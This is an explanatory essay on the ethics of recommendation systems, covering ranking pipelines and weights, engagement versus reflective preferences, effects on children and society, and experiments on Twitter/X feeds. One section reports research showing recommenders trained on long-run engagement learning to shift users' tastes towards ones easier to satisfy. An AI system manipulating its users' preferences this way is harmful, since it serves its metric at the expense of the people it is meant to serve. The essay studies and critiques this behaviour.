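# Ethics of AI recommendation systems: engagement, reliability and harm to users

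## How a platform decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a much larger stock. The items may be posts, videos, products, adverts or other people's accounts. A large platform runs many such systems, with one filling the main feed, another picking the next video and another suggesting groups to join. Most of them learn from engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lists maximising predicted engagement among the most common design approaches in the industry. The motive is mostly financial, because a platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer and click more.

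A ranking system that does well by these measures can still harm its users. It can show a teenager a long run of videos that damage her health, or a safety filter can stop working after an update without anyone noticing. The platform's ethical obligations in such cases depend on which engineering step introduced the harm and who could have set up that step differently.

### From billions of items to a few hundred

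*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces the usual design of recommendation systems to the size of their catalogues. By the 2010s, the largest held hundreds of millions of items, far too many for one ranking model to score each time someone opened an app. Systems therefore retrieve a smaller set of candidates and then rank those. Before either step, the platform removes items that its moderators or classifiers have found to break its rules.

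Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes in detail how Instagram selects items for Explore, the section where people go to discover something new. Several retrieval sources run together, each picking hundreds of items from a pool of billions. Some sources are simple, such as a list of trending posts. A more sophisticated one uses a pair of neural networks called "two towers". One network turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each item. Training adjusts both networks until a user's embedding is close to those of the items that person engages with. The system then retrieves the items whose embeddings are nearest to the user's.

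*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which closeness is an inner product, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose each list has only two entries, one for romance and one for horror. A viewer at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.82 with a film at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.18 with a film at (0.1, 0.9). Real systems use many more entries and learn them from data, so the entries have no labels.

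The two-tower design is fast because neither network needs the other's input, so Meta can compute the item embeddings in advance. It is also less accurate, because the networks cannot use facts that concern a particular user and item together, which Meta describes as usually the most powerful kind. Explore therefore narrows the candidates again, using a light ranking model that ranks thousands of them and passes the best 100 to a heavier model. Because the light model is trained to predict the heavy model's top choices, it also picks up any bias in the heavy model.

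### Predicting what each person will do

For every candidate, the heavy model estimates separate probabilities that this user will click, like it or tap "see less", among other actions. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed posts through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. They found that X's For You feed started from about 1,700 candidate posts and that its ranking model predicted 15 kinds of engagement for each.

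Platforms also use predictions about things other than engagement. Moehring and colleagues list two kinds. One is a score for the item itself, such as how informative it is or how likely it is to be spam. The other is a prediction of how a user would answer a survey question. A platform asks some users a question like "Is this item worth your time?" and trains a model to estimate how any given user would reply. Both are non-engagement signals, meaning information used in ranking that is not ordinary engagement.

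The models behind these steps changed considerably in 2025 and 2026. Newer rankers process a user's past actions in order, much as a language model processes words. *EASformer* (2026) defines the task as estimating P(y = 1 | S, N), the probability that a user responds (y = 1) given their ordered history S and other facts N about the user and the candidate. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes how one such model can handle both retrieval, by predicting the next item, and ranking, by predicting the action a user would take on a given item. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports deploying a sequence model in LinkedIn's feed under strict limits on response time. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) replaces many separate retrieval routes with a single generative system but keeps a fixed quota of candidates for each objective. These quotas matter because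 a ranking model cannot promote a post that retrieval never fetched.

Some platforms also use language models in their recommendation systems. A language model's embeddings can connect "electrical engineer" with posts on grid optimisation that share no words with it. According to ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait*, LinkedIn, Meta and YouTube all now retrieve by meaning in this way. X (2026) describes its current ranker as a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on the call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps.

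### The score and its weights

Probabilities alone do not put posts in order. Somebody has to decide how much a likely comment counts against a likely like, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Meta's published formula for Explore takes the predicted probabilities that a user will click on an item, like it, or choose to see less like it, and multiplies each by a weight. It adds the first two results and subtracts the third. The formula also includes terms that Meta does not list. The system orders items by the total, called the ranking score.

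A platform might have two posts to rank for a user. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B, perhaps an argument about parking, has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. The third row below adds a predicted survey rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B.

| Weights | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1, comment 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
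| Like 1, comment 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| Like 1, comment 15, survey 2 | 0.25 + 1.20 = 1.45 | 0.65 + 0.60 = 1.25 |

The top post changes from A to B and back to A as the weights change, even though the like and comment predictions stay the same. A more accurate model would not have settled which post belongs on top, because that depends on the value judgement in the weights. B overtakes A once the comment weight passes about 1.7, and A returns to the top once the survey weight passes about 1.3. A ratio of 15 to 1 is not extreme, since Bekavac and Mayer recall that a reply had 27 times the weight of a like in documentation from Twitter's 2023 release.

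Gamba and colleagues call a platform's choice of metric "a political choice embedded in a loss function", a loss function being the quantity that training tries to minimise. A platform that resolves only to avoid harm still has to make this choice. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against promoting false news gives no guidance on which of the remaining stories to promote. Some platforms replace the weighted sum with a neural network trained to output the score directly, but engineers must first assign a value to each past behaviour in the training data, so they still make the same kind of judgement, and outsiders have more difficulty finding it.

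A large weight partly reflects how rarely people take an action, and only partly how much the company cares about it. X left its working weights out of the 2025 release and published a set in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of that code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for reporting the post. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a user will take that action, and doesn't count actual likes or reports. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) soon spread, but it ignores these probabilities. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234. Reports are so rare that a modest weight would have almost no effect.

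Only the ratios between weights affect the order, so doubling every weight would leave every feed the same. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty on a predicted "not interested" tap rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December 2026. He now puts the weight on a like at 0.708, compared with JOPR's August figure of 0.5. If both readings are right, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own weight rose.

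### Rules that come after the score

After scoring items, the platform applies rules that remove some, move others down and space out repetitive ones. Demotion means lowering an item's ranking score so that fewer people see it, without removing it. X's code usually does this by multiplying the score by a number below 1. Under the default settings in the 2025 release, the multiplier is 0.75 for a post from an account the viewer does not follow and 0.75 for a reply. Both apply to a reply from an account the viewer does not follow, which therefore keeps 0.5625 of its score.

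How much a demotion lowers a post's rank depends on the scores of the other posts. Under the heavier of those cuts, post B in the second row above would drop from 0.65 to about 0.37 and still rank above post A at 0.25. Post B would fall to second only with a multiplier below about 0.38. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it demotes some kind of post while most users still see such posts near the top.

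Diversity rules work in a similar way. Explore may bar two posts in a row from the same author. According to JOPR, X gives an author's first post its full score, cuts the second to 62.5% and the third to 43.75%, and stops at a floor of 25%. These rules can benefit the company as well as users. Moehring and colleagues note that a monotonous feed may hold attention today but drive people away over months, and Meta says that such rules help it "achieve better online engagement".

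Safety checks can come before ranking, after it, or both. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that late removals leave no gaps. It applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the viewer follows, reasoning that a spam filter's mistakes do more damage when they hide something the viewer asked for. Some checks now use labels produced by language models. Bekavac and Mayer found four filters in the 2025 code that, when switched on, remove posts Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The release did not define these labels, so outsiders cannot check whether the filters treat speakers fairly.

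### Tests, guardrails and feedback loops

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. To choose between comment weights of 1 and 15, a platform would give each to a random group and compare the groups some weeks later. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in comments or time spent must come from the weight. Meta has automated part of this work for Explore. Engineers choose the settings to vary and the goal metric, and an optimisation program tries combinations on users, sometimes for more than a month. A quicker method estimates the results from past data in hours, but it needs a strong correlation between offline measures and live ones. With both methods, people still have to choose the goal, and if the goal is more comments, a weight of 15 may well perform better whether or not users are glad they wrote them.

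A guardrail metric is a measure with a set limit on how much a change can worsen it and still be released. Meta's optimisation program takes these limits, called regression thresholds, as an input. Suppose the limit on bullying reports is a 1% increase. If the heavier comment weight raises comments by 3% and bullying reports by 2%, the change fails regardless of the gain in comments. A guardrail is therefore stricter than a negative weight, which enough predicted likes can always outweigh. However, it protects only what the company measures, and somebody still has to pick the limit. Companies vary a good deal in how they act on such results.

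In a feedback loop, recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues explain why small distortions grow inside this loop. People can engage only with what they see, so a user who is never shown a folk song leaves the same record as one who dislikes folk. Items at the top of a list attract clicks because of their position, and those clicks are then treated as evidence that the items belong there. Creators also move towards whatever earned attention last time. X's code contains countermeasures against both the lack of exposure and creators' pursuit of attention. It can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place to find out whether people like it. According to Mick, it also now labels posts designed to attract replies. Predicted replies to these posts no longer count, according to X's description of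 the label, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch is on.

### Performance, reliability and user harm

Performance is how well a system does on the measures its company has chosen, such as time spent or return visits. Reliability is whether the system and its safeguards keep working as designed, including after updates and faults. User harm is damage that recommendations help cause to a user's health, safety, time or interests. A single item can cause it, such as a post that encourages self-harm. Moehring and colleagues stress that quantity can also cause harm, as when someone loses sleep watching videos that are individually unobjectionable. They also include unwanted contact, as when a system suggests groups whose members harass people, and the spread of private information.

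Performing well and avoiding harm can conflict. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A system that ranks posts only for engagement will score better on its own measures by showing more of these posts. Zuckerberg called this pattern of engagement natural. Moehring and colleagues reject that description because ranking rewards creators for making such posts in the first place, and they seem to be right, since the company chose the rewards.

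Improving performance can also make a platform less reliable. Each new model that raises engagement is another component to monitor and repair. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) acknowledges that as rapid innovation increased the number of models behind Instagram, maintaining a minimum standard across them became harder.

A safeguard or control can work as designed and still do harm. Stray and colleagues imagine a case where a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos make people with eating disorders worse. If she asks for dieting videos and the platform honours the request, its controls are reliable but she may get sicker. Overriding the request may protect her, but it makes the controls unreliable. Stray and colleagues leave open whether overriding it would be reasonable, or even obligatory.

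## Whether engagement shows what people want

Stray and colleagues imagine a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos and watches them. On reflection, she might wish the platform had shown her something else, but engagement data record only what she requested and watched. Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices imply they want, and most ranking systems rely on that inference. A considered preference is what a person would choose on reflection. If the two preferences usually match, a platform that maximises engagement is mostly serving its users and can deal with harms as exceptions. If they often differ, the system can fail people even when it works as its engineers intended.

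### The case for engagement

Every session leaves a record of what someone opened, skipped or finished, whereas surveys produce orders of magnitude less data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), who are critics of engagement ranking, make this comparison in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They add that even if an altruist wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank your feed purely for your benefit, it would still have to favour whatever you engage with, unless it had some other information about you.

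Behaviour also takes effort to fake. Anyone can say in a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour and a half. However, people do adjust their behaviour to influence their feeds. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants acted differently when they believed it would bring them better recommendations. Older participants, who might be expected to be naive about algorithms, did so too. A listener might skip a song she likes because she doesn't want 20 more like it. Her skip may still show fairly well what she wants from the feed, even though it wrongly suggests that she dislikes the song.

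The third argument is about paternalism. A company that disregards what people do needs another standard, and its managers' idea of worthwhile viewing has no special authority. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, discuss a proposal for recommenders that promote a good human life. They consider it unfeasible in practice because "millennia of reflection have not yet solved" the question of what such a life consists of.

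Some direct evidence suggests that personalised ranking makes people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings increased it substantially compared with a single bestseller list, though some shoppers gained much more than others. Prices help with this kind of estimate because a purchase shows how much someone was willing to pay for an item, a measure that free feeds lack.

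### What recommendations add at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate of what personalisation adds, using the viewing records of about two million American Netflix subscribers over 35 days. Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, so someone who plays a recommended thriller might have found it anyway. To account for this, the researchers built a model that gives each title a value based on the user's viewing history and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. They estimated the bonus from the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations. To check the model, they ran an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for randomly chosen subscribers. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

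In simulations, replacing the current system with random recommendations cut engagement by 16%. Showing everyone the same popular titles cut it by 12%, and using an older method of personalisation, of the kind Netflix used around 2015, cut it by 4%. By this estimate, personalisation accounts for roughly an eighth of viewing. The current system also spreads viewing across more titles than either the popular list or the older method.

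These figures measure viewing, not welfare. The study counts a person as engaged on any day they play something for a minimum number of minutes, whether or not they are glad they did. Zielnicki and colleagues, all of whom were employed or paid by Netflix, decline to make precise claims about the value to users because recommendations could raise viewing in several ways, each with different implications for welfare.

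A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), shows how viewing could rise while the average match gets worse. It analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers, in which one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements raised total viewing and the share that came from recommendations. In the study's model, better recommendations move some people from a blockbuster to a film they like more, which raises the average quality of the match. They also persuade people who would have done something else to watch a film they only mildly like, which lowers the average. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

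Netflix is also a favourable case for defenders of engagement, because subscribers pay a monthly fee and choose films fairly deliberately. People watching a feed of short videos make a new decision every few seconds or, with autoplay, none at all.

### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues begin with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The researchers assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so advertising cannot explain their result.

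In one model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and its interests count as the user's real interests.

This simplified example is not from the paper. Feed X is worth +0.2 per item to a user, compared with doing something else, and she views 10 items. Feed Y is worth −0.05 per item on average, and she views 20. X leaves her better off by 2.0, while Y leaves her worse off by 1.0. A platform that measures time spent will choose Y.

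In the model, a feed like Y can arise as follows. Suppose the user really wants the first 10 items, and each is worth 0.9 more than her alternative, for a gain of 9. She has then had enough but continues on impulse for 10 more. Each of these leaves her 1 worse off, because she gives up an alternative worth 1, so her net gain is −1. The good part of Y is better than anything in X, and she may sincerely like the app while regretting the evening she spent on it.

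The paper gives general formulas for the user's expected gain and the expected length of a session:

gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is the value of spending that time elsewhere. The chance that she stays interested after each item is q, and the chance that an item makes her continue on impulse, called moreishness, is p. With W set at 1, feed X has v = 1.2, q = 0.9 and p = 0, while feed Y has v = 1.9, q = 0.9 and p = 10/11. Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but as long as v is greater than W, a higher q increases the user's gain and a higher p reduces it. A platform therefore cannot tell from session length alone which of the two has changed.

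Suppose engineers make feed X steadily more moreish and change nothing else. Sessions grow from 10 items to 12 while the user's gain falls from 2 to 0, after which she stops coming. The company would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises time spent leaves the user with no gain.

Removing all temptation would also be a mistake, because moreish items are often more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item in feed X rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's gain then peaks at 3.0, when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Maximising time would lengthen sessions to about 15 items and bring her gain back to zero.

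Engagement is a good guide to what people want when none of the content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly equal value. Otherwise, it can mislead even about a user whose impulses don't conflict with what they want on reflection. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that would have taught them the same thing.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to doubt that social media meets these conditions. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than reflective judgements, which makes them easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour learns them best. This argument is theoretical, but researchers had already tested the gap between reactions and judgements on Twitter by asking users about the posts they saw.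 Lerman also describes the MusicLab experiment, which ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead attracted more downloads, and the same song could do well in one group and badly in an identical one. A song's quality, measured among people who saw no such ranking, predicted its success poorly.

### When return visits correct the error

Defenders of engagement can answer that companies should measure it over months instead of single sessions, because people who regret the time they spent on an app will come back less often. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds this assumption into a model in which visits become more frequent as content becomes more useful and stop if quality stays low. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits do show that feed Y is bad for the user, because she expects to be worse off if she opens the app and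 so never opens it.

But a feed can be worse than X and still be worth visiting. She also views 20 items on feed Z, with an average benefit of +0.05 per item and a total of +1.0. She keeps coming back, and spends twice as long as she would on X for half the benefit. Her time on the feed and her return visits both look good, and the company can't tell from her behaviour that X would serve her better.

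A company can partly correct for this because users' alternatives differ in value. Under the paper's formula, people stop visiting X once their alternative is worth 20% more than in the example. If Z has the same q and p as Y, they stop visiting Z once it is worth only 5% more. A company that switched from X to Z would therefore see longer sessions among fewer people, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a sign of junk food. The company has to count the people who left, because average time per active user would rise and make the switch look like a success.

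The correction also depends on users accurately predicting what they will get from a visit. New users may not know, and habitual users may return to feed Y anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model but note evidence that they may play a major part in overuse. They also note that people often arrive without deciding to, for example when a friend shares a video on another site.

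Besides measuring engagement, a platform can ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The platform can suggest a break, and if many people leave right away, they were probably staying on impulse. Facebook and YouTube have also used survey answers to help rank content.

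### Whether recommendations change what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worry that a recommender system may change its users' preferences. Some platforms train their recommenders with reinforcement learning, which can reward engagement over the long run and not just the next click. Such a system can increase engagement by satisfying people's tastes, or by shifting them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If shifting tastes raises long-run engagement, training will favour it even if nobody intended it.

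The researchers tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. They made users with certain other tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting people toward those tastes. They then scored the items users chose by three standards: users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

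| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the highest engagement and the worst scores by the other two standards. An ordinary engagement metric would not include those two scores, so a system with high engagement would rate well even if it had completely replaced what someone liked. The penalty removed most of the problem and kept about 70% of the long-run recommender's engagement.

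It is unclear how much of this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to expose the incentive, and they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Researchers have observed more modest effects. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites work showing that the ratings displayed beside items affect how much people like them. It also cites a study in which film recommendations narrowed over time, although the people who followed them had a positive experience. Narrowing does not prove that tastes changed, since the system may simply have learned them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) links a lasting rise in engagement after a platform's campaign to this kind of learning as well as to persuasion. None of this work shows a live platform changing people's tastes because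 the new ones are easier to satisfy.

Changing someone's preferences is not always wrong, since good teachers do it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) identifies the problem as large or rapid shifts that the system itself drives, especially those that leave a person worse off. It proposes limiting both the total change and its speed, measured against how preferences would otherwise have developed. That baseline is hard to choose, because random recommendations are easy to simulate but nobody forms their tastes that way. A strict limit would also restrict a system that led someone to discover opera.

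### Autonomy and paternalism

Milano and colleagues sort the ethical problems of recommenders in two ways. A system can reduce someone's welfare or violate their rights, and it can do either immediately or by exposing them to a risk. An inaccurate recommendation reduces welfare immediately, while an A/B test puts welfare at risk. Unfair treatment violates a right immediately, while a system that might leak sensitive information puts a right at risk. Imposing a risk can be wrong even if nothing bad follows, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who recovers. They found six areas of concern in the literature: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects.

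The two-selves model concerns only welfare. Even if engagement tracked welfare perfectly, someone could still object that a platform had violated their rights, most commonly on grounds of autonomy. A platform can use recommendations to nudge people, to try to hook them on one kind of content or to limit what they see. Milano and colleagues borrow the anthropologist Nick Seaver's comparison with traps. A trap works because its maker understands how the animal behaves and can get it to walk in on its own. Similarly, a user might make every tap freely and still have a complaint against the platform.

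The best reply is that somebody has to select from billions of items, and every selection steers people somewhere. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours accounts that post often. Users also push back, as the experiment on strategic behaviour found. Influence alone therefore does not make a recommendation wrong. It is still suspect when it works by keeping users from reflecting on a decision, as autoplay does, or when users would reject it if they understood it. The second test is hard to apply because people may not recognise themselves in the system's categories. A system may rely as heavily on "bought a novelty sweater" as on a category that means something to the person it describes, such as "dog owner".

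A platform that tries to protect people from their own impulses can be accused of paternalism. The accusation is serious if the company substitutes its own taste for theirs, but much weaker if it asks people whether last night's hour on the platform was worth it and acts on their answers. That still leaves open whether people's later judgments reflect what they want better than their choices in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues assume an answer. But someone who came home exhausted and watched 40 dog videos may call it a waste because that sounds more respectable, in which case the survey would underestimate how much they valued the videos.

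Platforms could also recommend less. Uğurel and Yabe study suggestions for outings, where a bad recommendation wastes time and petrol. They propose that a system should suggest a trip only when the trip is sufficiently likely to leave the person no worse off, or when the expected regret compared with the best alternative is small. Otherwise the system would make no suggestion, and people would choose for themselves. They tested these rules only on simulated travellers. A platform that applied them to an endless feed would sometimes have to stop the feed.

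### Children

The objection to paternalism is weakest for children. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) notes that the prefrontal cortex, which supports impulse control, is still developing in children and adolescents. The paper argues that this makes them particularly vulnerable to autoplay and endless scrolling. In the two-selves model, the reflective self has to foresee regret and stay away from a bad feed. If that ability is immature, a 13-year-old's return visits are weaker evidence of benefit than an adult's.

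A defender of engagement ranking can reply that teenagers have their own interests in finding information and friends, that a 16-year-old is more mature than a nine-year-old, and that parents should set the limits. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Lerman, who blames engagement ranking for many problems, acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health, and the evidence on Instagram's teenage users is part of that debate. These points matter when deciding how strict a limit should be, but they do not make a child's taps a better guide to what is good for the child, and parents cannot set the weights in a ranking score.

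### Harm to other people

Even a perfect measure of what viewers want on reflection would leave out the effects on other people. Someone might enjoy a false story about vaccines, approve of it on reflection and share it. Milano and colleagues found that, in most of the literature, researchers judged recommendations from the receiver's perspective and neglected everyone else. They cite work linking anti-vaccine propaganda to a decline in herd immunity.

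Some effects don't show up in any one person's record. Uğurel and Yabe describe a simulation by Mauro and colleagues in which recommendations sent each person to a greater variety of places but concentrated visits overall on the popular ones. Lerman argues that political hostility spreads through a feedback loop in which attacks on the other side get predictable reactions, ranking shows more of them, and users learn to write more. Effects on others can also be good. The improvements at Netflix moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, which presumably pleased the makers of those titles.

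The strongest reply is that the evidence is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that even large experiments on recommenders reach opposite conclusions, and that simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a study with automated accounts in which YouTube did not steer viewers towards radical content. When accounts with strong political histories began watching moderate videos, their recommendations changed after about 30 videos. Demoting lawful posts for the good of society on such evidence gives a company considerable power over public debate, but it already has that power because its ranking determines what spreads. The mixed evidence justifies demanding proof of a particular harm before acting on it, but does not justify leaving such harms out of the ranking altogether.

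### Who may choose the goal

The company has an obvious claim to choose what its system aims at, because it built the system and pays for it, and because people who dislike the result can leave. But leaving is an informed judgement only if people know what they are rejecting, and Milano and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell whose values a recommender serves.

Milano and colleagues warn that giving users the choice through filters and settings, though it seems fairer, can make them responsible for protecting themselves without giving them the means to do so. The most expert users end up the safest, and a user's filters reveal what content they find distressing. Governments have a public authority that companies lack, but an official "ethical filter" could also block citizens from seeing politically sensitive material.

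Another approach is to weigh several parties' interests openly. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi defend this approach against some objections in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, and find that designers of such systems take their method from neoclassical welfare economics. Welfare economics usually takes people's preferences as given, so the gap between revealed and considered preferences arises again for every party. The approach does make the trade-offs easier to see. Their earlier paper gives the example of a shop that recommends unpopular items to reduce unsold stock. Engineers may model this as a "bias" added to the system, but describing it as the shop's interest, which may be legitimate, lets people ask how much worse the customer's recommendations should become to serve it.

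## Ranking experiments on Twitter and X

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, lets users choose between its engagement ranking and a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers can therefore compare the two for the same person. Some have also changed the ranking themselves, using browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it.

### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

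*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A Chrome extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported which emotions each author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

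Earlier studies had found that angry posts attract more engagement, but that might only mean that people follow angry accounts. Comparing two feeds for the same person controls for which accounts they follow.

The results are in standard deviations, based here on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and political tweets alone expressed 0.75 more. Tweets in the engagement feed were also 0.24 more hostile to the opposing side. Readers felt 0.27 angrier, and their view of their political opponents was 0.17 worse. The researchers had predicted that the engagement feed would make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers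 did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, more anxious and sadder.

Participants wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time with the engagement ranking, but that measure did not show that its political tweets were less welcome.

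The researchers then built a third feed from the survey answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

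Ranking tweets by what people say they want can still show them insults about other people. This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that were not hostile, hostility fell sharply and the tilt towards the reader's own side did not increase. With only three possible scores, ties were presumably common, so the tie-break would have had a lot of influence. A platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

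The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

### Why a feed might work against its user's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, suggest that replies may be partly responsible. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They compared the values in the feeds with those the users said they held, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

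People tended to follow accounts that expressed values similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but just above zero for Republicans.

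People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats tended slightly to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. A user may reply to a post because she thinks it is outrageous, and X's ranking gives predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes, so it could learn to show her more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this feedback loop experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

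### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how weeks of using one feed affect people, which a snapshot of two feeds cannot show. They paid active American users to stay on either X's default algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test both switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and switching it off for algorithmic-feed users.

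| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

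Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations overall, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

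The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common there, while posts from political activists were 27% more common.

Switching the algorithm off may not undo its effects, because it can change whom people follow. If the algorithm shows a woman posts by an activist she has never heard of and she follows him, she will still see his posts when she goes back to the chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from everyone she follows.

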